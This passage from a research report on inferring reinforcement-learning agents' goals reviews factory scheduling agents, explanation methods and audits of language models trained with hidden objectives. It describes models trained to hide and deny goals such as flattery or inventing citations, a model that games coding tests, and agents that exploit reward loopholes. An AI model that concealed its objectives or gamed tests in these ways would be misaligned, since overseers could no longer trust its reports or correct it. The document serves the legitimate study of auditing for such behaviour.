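A study of another production task suggests that α_se, the weight the factory agent's designers chose for setup effort, is an unreliable guide to the agent's priorities. Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025, *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*) trained agents for a company that builds special machinery and needs floor space to install and test each machine. The agent assigns every order a place and a start date, mainly to keep machines from waiting but also to deliver on time. The researchers tried 117 reward functions, changing one design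 choice at a time, and judged each agent on 50 schedules for real orders.

In the published results, the average waiting time was 42.3 days with the worst reward functions and 12.8 days with the best. On-time delivery rose from 13.5 to 49.5 per cent. Much of this variation came from something other than how the formula weighted the goals. Heavy penalties for forbidden actions made the results much worse, and agents that received a reward only at the end of an episode also did badly. But it made little difference whether the reward fell with waiting time in steps, in a straight line or along a curve.

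An examiner can't infer a goal's weight from how well the agent achieves it, as a study by Wegmann and colleagues shows. Their best reward function scored only waiting time, but its agent also did best on on-time delivery, even though it apparently did not receive due dates as an input. A machine that waits less tends to be ready sooner, so reducing waiting time also helped the agent meet due dates. Wegmann and colleagues studied only one task, and they acknowledge that changing one choice at a time may not find the best reward formula.

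### One value estimate for each objective

Reward decomposition makes conflicts between goals visible in the agent's own forecasts. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it as a method of explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). Many agents estimate a single value Q(s, a), the return they expect after taking action a in state s. If the reward is a weighted sum of several terms, this expected return is one too, so an agent can learn a separate estimate for each term:

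Q(s, a) = w₁ · Q₁(s, a) + w₂ · Q₂(s, a)

Suppose that the station has just built product 5, that product 8 is running short, and that both weights are 1.

| Action | Idle time | Setup effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with product 5 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Switch to product 8 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The agent switches because the 3 points it saves on idle time outweigh the 2 points of setup effort. If the setup weight doubles, switching scores −1 − 4 = −5, which is below the −4 for continuing, so the agent continues. The two actions tie when the setup weight is 1.5. A feature score for the stock of product 8 could not separate the idle-time points from the setup points.

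Doubling the weight in the table only re-scores the existing agent's forecasts. An agent trained with the doubled weight would also make different decisions later, so all its forecasts could change.

Reward decomposition requires the designers to record each term of the reward separately and train one estimate for each. These estimates must all assume the same future behavior. If the idle-time estimate assumed a policy that only avoids idle time, and the setup estimate assumed one that only avoids changeovers, their sum would describe a future that no single policy could produce. The factory's reward already has separate terms for criticality, low stock and setup effort, so recording them would be easy. The criticality and low-stock terms would still be proxies, and a score of −4 on either would mean expected penalties, not seconds of waiting. The strict-order algorithms above already learn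 separate estimates.

An examiner can train new value estimates for a finished agent on simulated runs without changing its policy. In the factory, the examiner can instead simulate both choices, as in the search for bugs, and count idle seconds and setup effort separately. Neither method tests whether a table of the results helps planners understand the agent better.

These counts show what a decision leads to, but not what the agent's network predicted. If the agent switches when the counts and the intended weights favour continuing, it may have misjudged the consequences, or it may weigh the goals differently than intended. Examining many decisions helps to distinguish these explanations, because random misjudgements should make the agent switch too early about as often as too late, whereas a wrong weight on setup effort should make most of the errors fall in the same direction.

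### Finding the point at which the agent switches

An examiner can also measure the rate of exchange by changing the agent's input. The test starts from a state in which the station has just built product 5 and the agent would continue building it. The examiner raises the criticality of product 8 in small steps, keeps everything else fixed, and notes the level at which the agent switches. The examiner can then compare that level with the switching point that the intended weights imply.

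In an invented example, the intended weight α_se is 0.3, and switching now instead of later saves penalties worth half of product 8's criticality. A changeover with setup effort q then pays off if

0.5 · criticality > 0.3 · q

For a changeover with an effort of 2, the agent should switch at a criticality of 1.2. If it switches only at 1.8, the penalties it avoids are worth 0.9, so it behaves as if each unit of setup effort had a weight of 0.45, which is 1.5 times the intended weight.

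One changeover is not enough for this test, as a comparison of two faulty agents shows.

| Setup effort of the changeover | Intended switching point | Agent with 1.5 times the intended weight | Agent with a fixed reluctance to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The agent in the last column ignores how much effort a changeover takes, but it passes if the examiner tests only the changeover with an effort of 2. The factory's eight product types allow 56 changeovers, so the examiner has many others to test.

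The examiner should raise criticality in two ways, by increasing demand and by reducing stock. If the agent switches at a different criticality with each method, it does not use the ratio as the designers defined it. Testing the whole range instead of stopping at the first switch also makes sense, because the agent might return to product 5 when product 8 becomes even more urgent, which would itself be a fault.

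The hardest part is calculating the intended switching point, because the agent maximises its return over many decisions. The calculation above counts the full setup effort of switching to product 8, but the factory needs product 8, so the station must make that changeover eventually. Switching now adds effort only if the station must return to product 5 afterwards. If the factory needs no more of product 5, the added effort is zero, and even a slight criticality justifies switching. If it does need more, and switching back takes an effort of 4, the intended switching point is 2.4. An agent that switches at 1.8 is therefore too slow in the first case and too quick in the second.

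A company can avoid this problem by comparing the agent with other agents instead of with a calculation. It could train some agents with the intended weight, some with half that weight and some with double, then find each agent's switching points in the same states. Every agent then faces the same long-term effects. The company would need several agents for each weight, because agents trained on the same formula can differ widely in setup effort.

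### Working backwards from recorded decisions

If an examiner has only a record of decisions and a simulation, each decision still limits what the weights can be. Let k be the weight of setup effort divided by the weight of idle time. In the example of reward decomposition, switching saved 3 points of idle time and cost 2 points of setup effort. An agent that switches in that situation must have a k below 1.5. Further invented decisions narrow the range:

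| Idle time saved by switching | Extra setup effort | Agent's choice | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Switch | k < 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | Continue | k > 1 |
| 5 | 4 | Switch | k < 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | Switch | k < 10 |

After these four decisions, k must lie between 1 and 1.25. The last decision was so easy that it added nothing.

The accuracy of this method depends on the number of close decisions. Suppose the two weights add up to 1, the agent gives each goal a weight of 0.5 and never makes a mistake, and the setup weight at which each decision would change is random between 0 and 1. Six decisions then narrow the setup weight to a range 0.28 wide on average, twenty to about 0.10, and a hundred to about 0.02. The factory agent changed products only six times in the recorded week, and many of its decisions to continue were probably easy, so its record would give only a rough estimate.

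Real agents are not perfectly consistent, so the conclusions from different decisions can contradict each other. The usual remedy is to model the probability of a choice:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · idle time saved − b · extra setup effort))

Standard statistical software can estimate a and b from the record, and the ratio b / a is the estimate of k. The agent almost always follows its weights if both numbers are large, and chooses nearly at random if both are close to zero.

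This model assumes that the agent follows a weighted sum, and it returns a value of k even if the agent does something else. An agent that ranks its objectives in strict order always switches when this saves idle time, so the upper limit on k keeps falling as closer decisions are recorded. An agent with a threshold produces contradictory decisions because it accepts any amount of setup effort while idle time is above the threshold and none when it is below. The examiner should therefore check whether contradictory decisions follow a pattern before treating them as noise. Even a complete and consistent record can fit more than one reward function.

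### Do feature scores change when the reward changes?

Fischer and colleagues explained only one agent, so they could not tell whether different priorities would have led to different feature scores. Testing this requires agents that differ only in their reward.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the video game Pong, in which the agent moves a paddle to return a ball. They added a second ball and trained 50 agents on a version where hitting it earned a reward and 50 on a version where it didn't. They then computed how much each pixel influenced the network and added up these scores for each object on the screen, using the same set of images throughout.

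The scores reflected the reward. Agents rewarded for the second ball scored higher for that ball, while agents that earned nothing for it scored higher for the first. The separation between the two groups was 0.97, on a scale where 0 means they overlap completely and 1 means they are fully separate. The scores also matched the agents' behavior. The researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both, and the agents mostly went for the ball with the higher score. Swapping the balls' colors did not change this, and three other methods of computing the scores gave consistent results.

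This is the best evidence here that feature scores can reveal a difference in objectives, but two other results limit what an examiner can infer from them. Agents that earned nothing for the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes played it, so an examiner who saw only their scores might conclude that the designers had rewarded it. Beylier and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on unmodified Atari games and found that the scores differed even though the reward was the same. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, agents trained with two of the algorithms gave about 60 per cent of their attention to the bricks, while agents trained with the other two gave about 20 per cent. A difference in scores is therefore evidence of different objectives only if everything else about the training was the same.

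Wu (2026) studied a setting closer to a factory in *Adaptive Distributed Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow. Wu simulated a workshop with five work centres, random job arrivals, machine breakdowns and setup times that depend on the order of jobs. An agent at each centre chooses between dispatching rules, such as taking the job with the shortest setup time. The reward is a weighted sum of tardiness (how late jobs finish) and setup time. The weights are inputs to the network and change at random between training episodes, so a single agent learns to act under many priorities.

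Wu computed SHAP scores with all the weight on setup time, with all of it on tardiness, and with equal weights. Wu apparently used the same trained agents each time rather than training separate ones. Wu concludes that the agents shift their attention from setup features to due-date features when the priority changes, but the published rankings of the 43 inputs only partly support this. The table shows how four inputs ranked with all the weight on setup time and with all of it on tardiness.

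| Input | Centre 0 | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Centre 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the nearest due date | 21 → 17 | 20 → 5 | 17 → 10 | 17 → 7 | 31 → 22 |
| Variation in setup times | 4 → 18 | 8 → 7 | 5 → 16 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Average setup time | 15 → 9 | 18 → 8 | 19 → 14 | 13 → 16 | 7 → 18 |
| Number of waiting jobs | 2 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

The nearest due date rose in rank in all five centres, although its score fell slightly in centres 0 and 4. Wu's statement that setup features rank near the bottom when only tardiness counts does not fit the table. The variation in setup times still ranked fourth in two centres, and the average setup time rose in three. This may be because long setups also make jobs late. The number of waiting jobs stayed at or near the top whatever the priority, so an examiner would learn nothing about the agent's goals from it.

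Scores also understate the influence of due dates when an agent chooses between rules. If a long queue leads the agent to pick the rule that takes the most urgent job first, the queue length gets the high score, even though the due dates decide which job comes next.

The two inputs that contain the weights for the agents' goals have SHAP scores of zero in every centre and under every setting. Wu takes the zero for the setup weight as a sign that the agent ignores setups when only tardiness counts, but the score is also zero when only setup time counts. The weights probably appear to have no influence because they were constant within each analysis, and SHAP assigns zero to an input that never differs from the background.

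An agent that takes the weights as an input could still help examine another agent. Wu tested the trained agents under 51 weightings, from all the weight on one goal to all of it on the other. An examiner could train such an agent for the Miele factory, run it under the same range of weightings, and look for the one that best reproduces the other agent's decisions.

The factory's designers would need a stricter test than Wu's to find out whether feature scores can measure the setup weight. They could train ten agents with no setup weight, ten with the intended weight and ten with double the intended weight, then score all thirty on the same states. If the score for the last product built differs as much among agents with the same weight as it does between the groups, the designers can't use it to estimate the setup weight.

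## How often do people and auditing tools identify an agent's actual goal?

Beylier and colleagues showed that feature scores can differ when rewards differ, but a person still has to interpret the scores correctly. In the factory case, Fischer and colleagues concluded that the agent responds to criticality and setup effort. Nobody can check whether that conclusion is correct, because nobody independently knows what the agent learned to pursue.

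Researchers train agents on goals they choose, called planted objectives, so that they know the correct answers. They then give an examiner explanations of the agents without revealing which agent has which goal, and count how many goals the examiner identifies correctly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives two reasons for using planted misbehaviour in language models: when misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about it and struggle to control everything else that might affect the result.

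Giving an agent a known goal takes some care, because the reward doesn't determine what the agent ends up preferring. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play Pacman, a video game in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Normal pills earned the smallest reward, yet the agent mainly went for them because the maze is full of them. The researchers therefore watched each of their agents play several full games and looked at its value estimates before deciding what it actually preferred.

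### Four explanations of the same agents

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether people can identify an agent's goal. The study used four agents trained on Ms. Pacman with different rewards. The first was rewarded for each dot it ate, the second for eating ghosts and the energy pills that briefly make them edible, and the third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

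The 100 participants saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's behavior and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each participant answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, which gives 400 answers per type. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
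| Similar episodes | A video of what the agent did in training after a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards | Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A description in words of the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

If everyone guessed, about five participants in 100 would get at least three of the four questions right. Five did with the saliency maps, eight with the next action, nine with the predicted rewards and 44 with the videos.

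One goal inflated the second-best result. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign in the chart, and they identified it 50.5 per cent of the time. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30 per cent. Even with the videos, participants often confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 46 per cent of answers named pills and ghosts and only 41 per cent named dots.

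Towers and colleagues point out that the two more successful explanations cover what happens over time, while the other two cover only the next move. This difference plausibly matters because a goal concerns the total reward over a whole game, and a single move usually fits several goals. The study doesn't prove that it caused the better results, since the explanations also differed in other ways, such as being a video or an image. Like the two less successful explanations, the factory's feature scores explain one action at a time.

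Participants were poor judges of their own answers. With the videos, accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones, but with the next action, very confident answers were right only 21 per cent of the time. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and 24 per cent of those 188 were right. Their ratings of how well they had understood each explanation were no better a guide to accuracy. They rated the next action almost as highly as the videos, although their accuracy with it was 24 percentage points lower, and they gave the lowest rating to the predicted rewards, which had the second-highest accuracy. Planners' own opinions may therefore be a poor measure of whether a chart helped them understand an agent.

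The researchers acknowledge some weaknesses in the study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, the study did not check whether participants kept paying attention, and it asked only four questions per explanation. More motivated people might do better, but probably not by much, because the time participants took was only weakly correlated with their accuracy.

The saliency method's developers had reported better results. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) found, based partly on a study with people looking at chess positions, that its maps were easier for humans to interpret than those of existing methods. Both results can be true, because a map can be easier to interpret than other maps without showing people the agent's goal.

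### Choosing which decisions to show

Earlier studies asked people about agents' priorities rather than a single goal. For *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, first published in 2021, Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained three Pacman agents. One used the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty of 100 when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched short clips of each agent, named up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy, and chose which of two agents they would let play for them.

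Some participants saw clips of randomly chosen moments, while others saw clips of moments when the agent expected its possible actions to have very different results. The second group did significantly better at both tasks. Half the participants also saw saliency maps laid over the clips, but the maps made no significant difference. Most people didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers, and one wondered whether an AI that "looked" around the board was better or worse than one that concentrated on a small area. The maps may have helped people describe strategies in their own words, but only with the second kind of clip, and that result was not statistically significant.

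Which decisions a planner sees matters even more in the factory, where the agent changed products only six times in 103 decisions. A planner who sees five randomly chosen decisions has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no changeover, and would then learn almost nothing about how the agent trades setup effort against idle time.

Septon and colleagues then replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, which gives a separate value estimate for each goal. They tested it on Pacman and on a simulated highway, where agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The 127 highway participants and 159 Pacman participants compared the goals in pairs and said which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. Those who saw the separate estimates did significantly better in both environments, while well-chosen clips helped significantly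 only in Pacman.

The hardest cases were agents with similar weights on two goals. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and participants' success in judging it varied widely:

| What participants saw | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% |
| Important moments | 26% |
| Random moments with separate estimates | 44% |
| Important moments with separate estimates | 55% |

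These groups were small, so the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. But even with the best combination, people were wrong almost half the time in this close case. The factory's designers also face a close case if idle time is only "slightly prioritized" over setup effort, as Fischer and colleagues put it.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task unusually well, because participants were asked about the agent's preferences and the charts displayed these almost directly. This limits what the study shows about explanation methods in general, but it is a good reason for a company that wants to know its agent's priorities to use reward decomposition. Participants did better with the charts but were no more satisfied than those who watched well-chosen clips.

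### Seeing the goal one expects

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Fischer and colleagues raise this concern about explanations, and the answers Towers and colleagues collected may illustrate it.

When participants saw only the next action, they chose survival or eating dots in 255 of 400 answers, although one of these was the correct goal in only 200. They chose losing a life 86 times and eating pills and ghosts 59 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was doing something sensible, but call for more research.

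People's errors were more systematic with the saliency maps. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Participants most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the objects people consider important for a goal and those that influence the network. If so, asking more people wouldn't help, because they would make similar errors.

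These participants were members of the public. Production planners know far more about their subject, which could help them notice an odd score but also makes it easy for them to think of explanations for it, such as a setup that was worth saving or another product that was more urgent. A planner who expects the agent to prevent idle time will see that goal in a chart where low stock favours building a product, but an agent that refills whatever runs out first would produce much the same chart.

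A company could measure this bias by having planners judge a set of charts that includes placebos, which come from a different agent or from a network with random weights. If planners accept the placebos as often as the real charts, their approval reflects their expectations and not the agent.

People may also resist the bias better if they can look for counterexamples themselves. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search a library of recordings for clips of an agent's behavior by setting conditions for how a clip starts, how it ends and what happens in between. In the game Frogger, for example, an agent sometimes moved backwards for no apparent reason. A user could request every clip in which it did so even though the road ahead was free.

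In a test of finding faults in agents, participants with some knowledge of AI did better with this system than with a fixed summary. The researchers also saw participants form their own hypotheses and then confirm or reject them. A factory planner could ask the system for every decision in which product 8 had less than an hour's stock and the agent continued with product 5. The system finds only recorded behavior, so it needs a large library of simulated weeks.

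### A trial for planners

The percentages from these games don't transfer to the factory. Planners would see named features, each with a sign showing whether it counted for or against a product, which is much more informative than a bright patch on a screen. But their task would be harder, because they need to distinguish agents that have the same two goals in different proportions, while Towers and colleagues' participants chose between four very different goals.

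The company could use the same testing method with its planners. It could show them charts of the same decisions from agents trained with no setup weight, the intended weight and double that weight, and ask which weight each agent had. With 30 independent answers, guessing would give 10 correct on average, and 15 or more only about 4 per cent of the time. Using several agents for each weight would prevent planners from passing by learning to recognise one agent.

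A second group of planners should answer the same questions using only the production schedules. An agent that ignores setup effort probably changes products more often, and anyone can see that in the schedule. If the planners with charts do no better than this group, the charts add nothing, even if the answers are accurate.

### Auditing language models with hidden goals

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale and have run the most extensive trials with planted objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it with a range of tools, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

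People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the auditor and gave it 56 models to examine. They trained each one from an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior. The auditor could question a model at length and then made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

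With ordinary questions alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time. These are the best and worst results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| Having the model write what a user would say next | 53.2% |
| Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
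| Reading transcripts of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful tools came with a second language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without that model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary questions, partly because the auditor rarely used them. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the auditor never used it.

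Tools for examining a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models given the stronger of two kinds of training against admissions. The average success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, ranging from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group to 22.2 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 points.

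Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could supply the right evidence without leading the auditor to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool identified internal features connected with the input and output of competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The attempt to make models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these. A planner using an accurate feature chart could likewise miss relevant evidence or follow false leads, so a trial has to measure the planner's conclusion as well as the chart's accuracy.

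### Do planted goals resemble accidental ones?

All these results depend on whether planted goals are as hard to find as goals that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then compared how easily several tools could reveal it.

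The differences were large and mostly followed no consistent pattern. Researchers usually plant a habit by training a finished model further on examples of it. When they instead included the examples in the model's original training, which is closer to how an accidental habit would arise, the habit was often among the hardest to find. On average, a habit was also harder to find when the model had learned it from another model's answers than when the researchers had trained it in directly. One tool, a language model that describes another model's internal activity, identified the habit in 16.3 per cent of cases when it came from another model's answers and in 41.1 per cent when it was trained in directly. The tools generally worked best when they could compare the model with a version from before the habit was planted, which a real auditor often doesn't have.

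This suggests that audits of planted goals overstate how well the tools work. But planting a goal can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026, *How to train your model organism*) found that models other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule were damaged by the training. The models scored 85.7 per cent as high as the original model on general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with less damage, one tool for reading internal activity tended to recover the rule better in the models whose abilities improved most.

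To limit the damage, they blend the planted model with the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_planted

W is the networks' weights, and q lies between 0 and 1. A low q preserves the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behavior, so the researchers look for a value that keeps enough of both. Some ways of planting a goal make it too easy to find and others make it too hard, so nobody can predict how a tool would do on a real model just by subtracting a few points from its benchmark score.

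A factory can plant a realistic goal for examiners to find more easily than language model developers can, because its agent is small enough to train from scratch many times. The factory can train an agent on a faulty reward from the start, so the planted goal arises in much the same way as an accidental one. This agent should also schedule about as well as the real one, or examiners will recognise it by its bad results.

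The factory case includes faults that nobody planted. With lots of 10 units, some of Müller and colleagues' agents learned to fill the buffer with unwanted products until the line locked up. An examiner could apply Fischer and colleagues' check to a mixture of these agents and sound ones, without knowing which had locked up the line. The records would have to stop before the lockup, because the fault is obvious after that. If the check can't separate the two groups, it would probably miss a similar fault in an agent with an unknown history.

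### Reasons as evidence

Language models can state reasons for their decisions, which seems an easier way to learn their goals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how useful such reasons are. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. Some models learned to give the true reason for each decision, some to give a false reason based on other fields, and the rest to give none.

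Another language model then saw ten decisions, with or without extra evidence, and predicted the decisions in 90 new cases. Its accuracy depended on the kind of model it was judging:

| Evidence | Models trained to give no reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| With stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
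| With gradient scores | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching is a more refined method related to gradient scores. True reasons helped the reader more than any tool did, but false ones left it slightly worse off than no reasons. The reader can't tell true reasons from false ones by their wording, so it would have to test them, for example by changing the field that the model names and checking whether the decision changes.

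This experiment is closer to the factory than the video games are, because it uses named inputs and scores much like Input × Gradient. The scores helped the reader identify which fields mattered considerably more than they helped it predict decisions. Without stated reasons, relevance patching raised a measure of how well the reader identified the relevant fields by 16.8 points, but raised its prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points. For rules with four fields, predictions were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent when the reader saw only the decisions. Knowing that a field matters doesn't reveal the level at which it changes the decision, and a company needs that level to work out the rate at which the agent trades idle time against setup effort.

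Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program, which finds rules of the right form that fit the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. It scored 78.5 per cent on the models that gave false reasons, practically the same as relevance patching, without access to the models' internal activity. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as looking inside the network. The factory's designers can name several candidate rules, such as building the most critical product or refilling whatever runs out first, so they may learn as much from comparing these with the recorded decisions as from a feature chart.

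The reasons in this experiment were true or false by design, so the results don't show how often language models misstate their reasons in ordinary use. Zhong and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models can give fluent reasons that don't reflect how they reached an answer. Many of the models in *AuditBench* readily admitted their hidden behavior at first. After further training, they admitted it far less often but still showed the behavior. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no hidden goal.

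The factory agent can't state reasons, but Fischer and colleagues recommend giving planners the hypotheses in plain language as the explanation of the agent if the feature scores agree with them. If the hypotheses are wrong, planners, like the reader with false reasons, could predict the agent less well than if they had studied its schedules. To check this before distributing the explanation, the company can ask planners who have read it and planners who have seen only schedules to predict the agent's next product in the same new states.

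## What do new situations and readable policies reveal that past decisions do not?

Planners who can predict the agent's next product in ordinary weeks may still be wrong about its goal. If two goals call for the same decisions in every recorded week, nobody can tell from the record which one the agent learned. To find out, an examiner can test the agent in situations where the goals call for different decisions, or the company can use a policy people can read.

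### Two goals that recommend the same actions

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so collecting the coin and reaching the end required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

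The reward formula rewarded the coin throughout, so it was not at fault. The small-lot factory agents, by contrast, found a loophole in their reward.

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it lacks skill. A factory agent that has never seen a certain product mix might plan badly by any standard, whereas an agent with the wrong goal would plan badly by the company's standard but well by another, for example by keeping setup effort very low while final assembly waits. The examiner should therefore score the agent's plan in each new situation twice, once against the intended goal and once against the goal it is suspected of pursuing instead.

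If product 5 had the highest demand in every training week, an agent that keeps product 5 in stock first would do almost as well as one that keeps every station supplied, and their schedules would look similar. More records of similar weeks would not show which goal the agent had learned, and neither would feature scores computed from those records. In the two weeks that Fischer and colleagues analysed, the agent never built products 2, 3 or 6.

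### How often training has to separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how common situations that separate the true goal from a substitute need to be in training. In their main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a substitute goal. They call a maze "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the substitute goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount.

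Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in a distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds the best policy. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best average return can stop at the corner policy. For example, if 1 per cent of training mazes are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best average return, the resulting agent can ignore the cheese completely. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

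The proposed remedy uses regret, which is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. Steinmetz and colleagues use the same gap to define a bug. In minimax-regret training, a second program, the adversary, selects the situations in which the agent's regret is highest. The corner policy has little regret on average, but the adversary can select only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so that the agent trains on these until it learns to look for the cheese.

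The guarantee holds because a policy that observes the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in any mixture of mazes, including mixtures that were rare in training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simulated tasks, with the share of distinguishing levels, α, between 0.001 and 10 per cent. Ordinary training, which samples from a fixed mixture of levels, needed a share of about 10 per cent in two tasks and about 1 per cent in the third. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent. The strongest method, which could edit mazes and used the best possible score for each, worked at every share above zero that they tried. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough for ordinary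 training in CoinRun. The thresholds differ so much between tasks that a factory can't adopt any of them as a safe share.

Access to the best possible score mattered. Without it, the adversary used the highest score the agent had ever reached in a level. In a task with keys and chests, the distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely reached a high score there by chance and the adversary underestimated the agent's regret. The method that edits mazes then did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also needs a way to reach distinguishing levels. When training contained none, the method that edits mazes could prevent the failure only if its edits could create them.

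The approach also assumes that the reward is right in unusual situations, which is doubtful for the factory. If the company measures regret in the factory's reward, training will make the agent avoid criticality more reliably, even where criticality predicts idle time poorly. The company could instead measure regret in seconds of idle time, comparing the agent's schedule with the best one any method has found. That would still underestimate regret whenever a better schedule exists.

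### What earlier training leaves behind

The factory agent trained in three stages, and only the last penalized setup effort. Brown and Young (2026) study how training in stages affects an agent's goals in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and color in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced 96 more agents.

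Brown and Young placed all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair, and many of the objects were new to the agents. They then gave each object a single score per agent. Although nothing in the training determined the agents' choices, these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back. Behavior in new situations can therefore be consistent enough for an examiner to learn from a limited number of tests.

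The agents' preferences also depended on their history:

- Shape usually influenced their choices more than color, although both identified the goal equally well.
- Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal did not have those features.
- If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have.

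If the last result carried over to the factory, an agent that had learned to avoid criticality in all three stages might give setup effort less weight than the formula does. This is speculative, because a setup penalty is very different from a colored shape in a maze. Müller and colleagues' small-lot agents also showed the opposite pattern, with the setup penalty dominating early in the third stage. But both studies suggest that an examiner should ask for the whole training history as well as the final reward formula.

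### Probing a compressed-air controller

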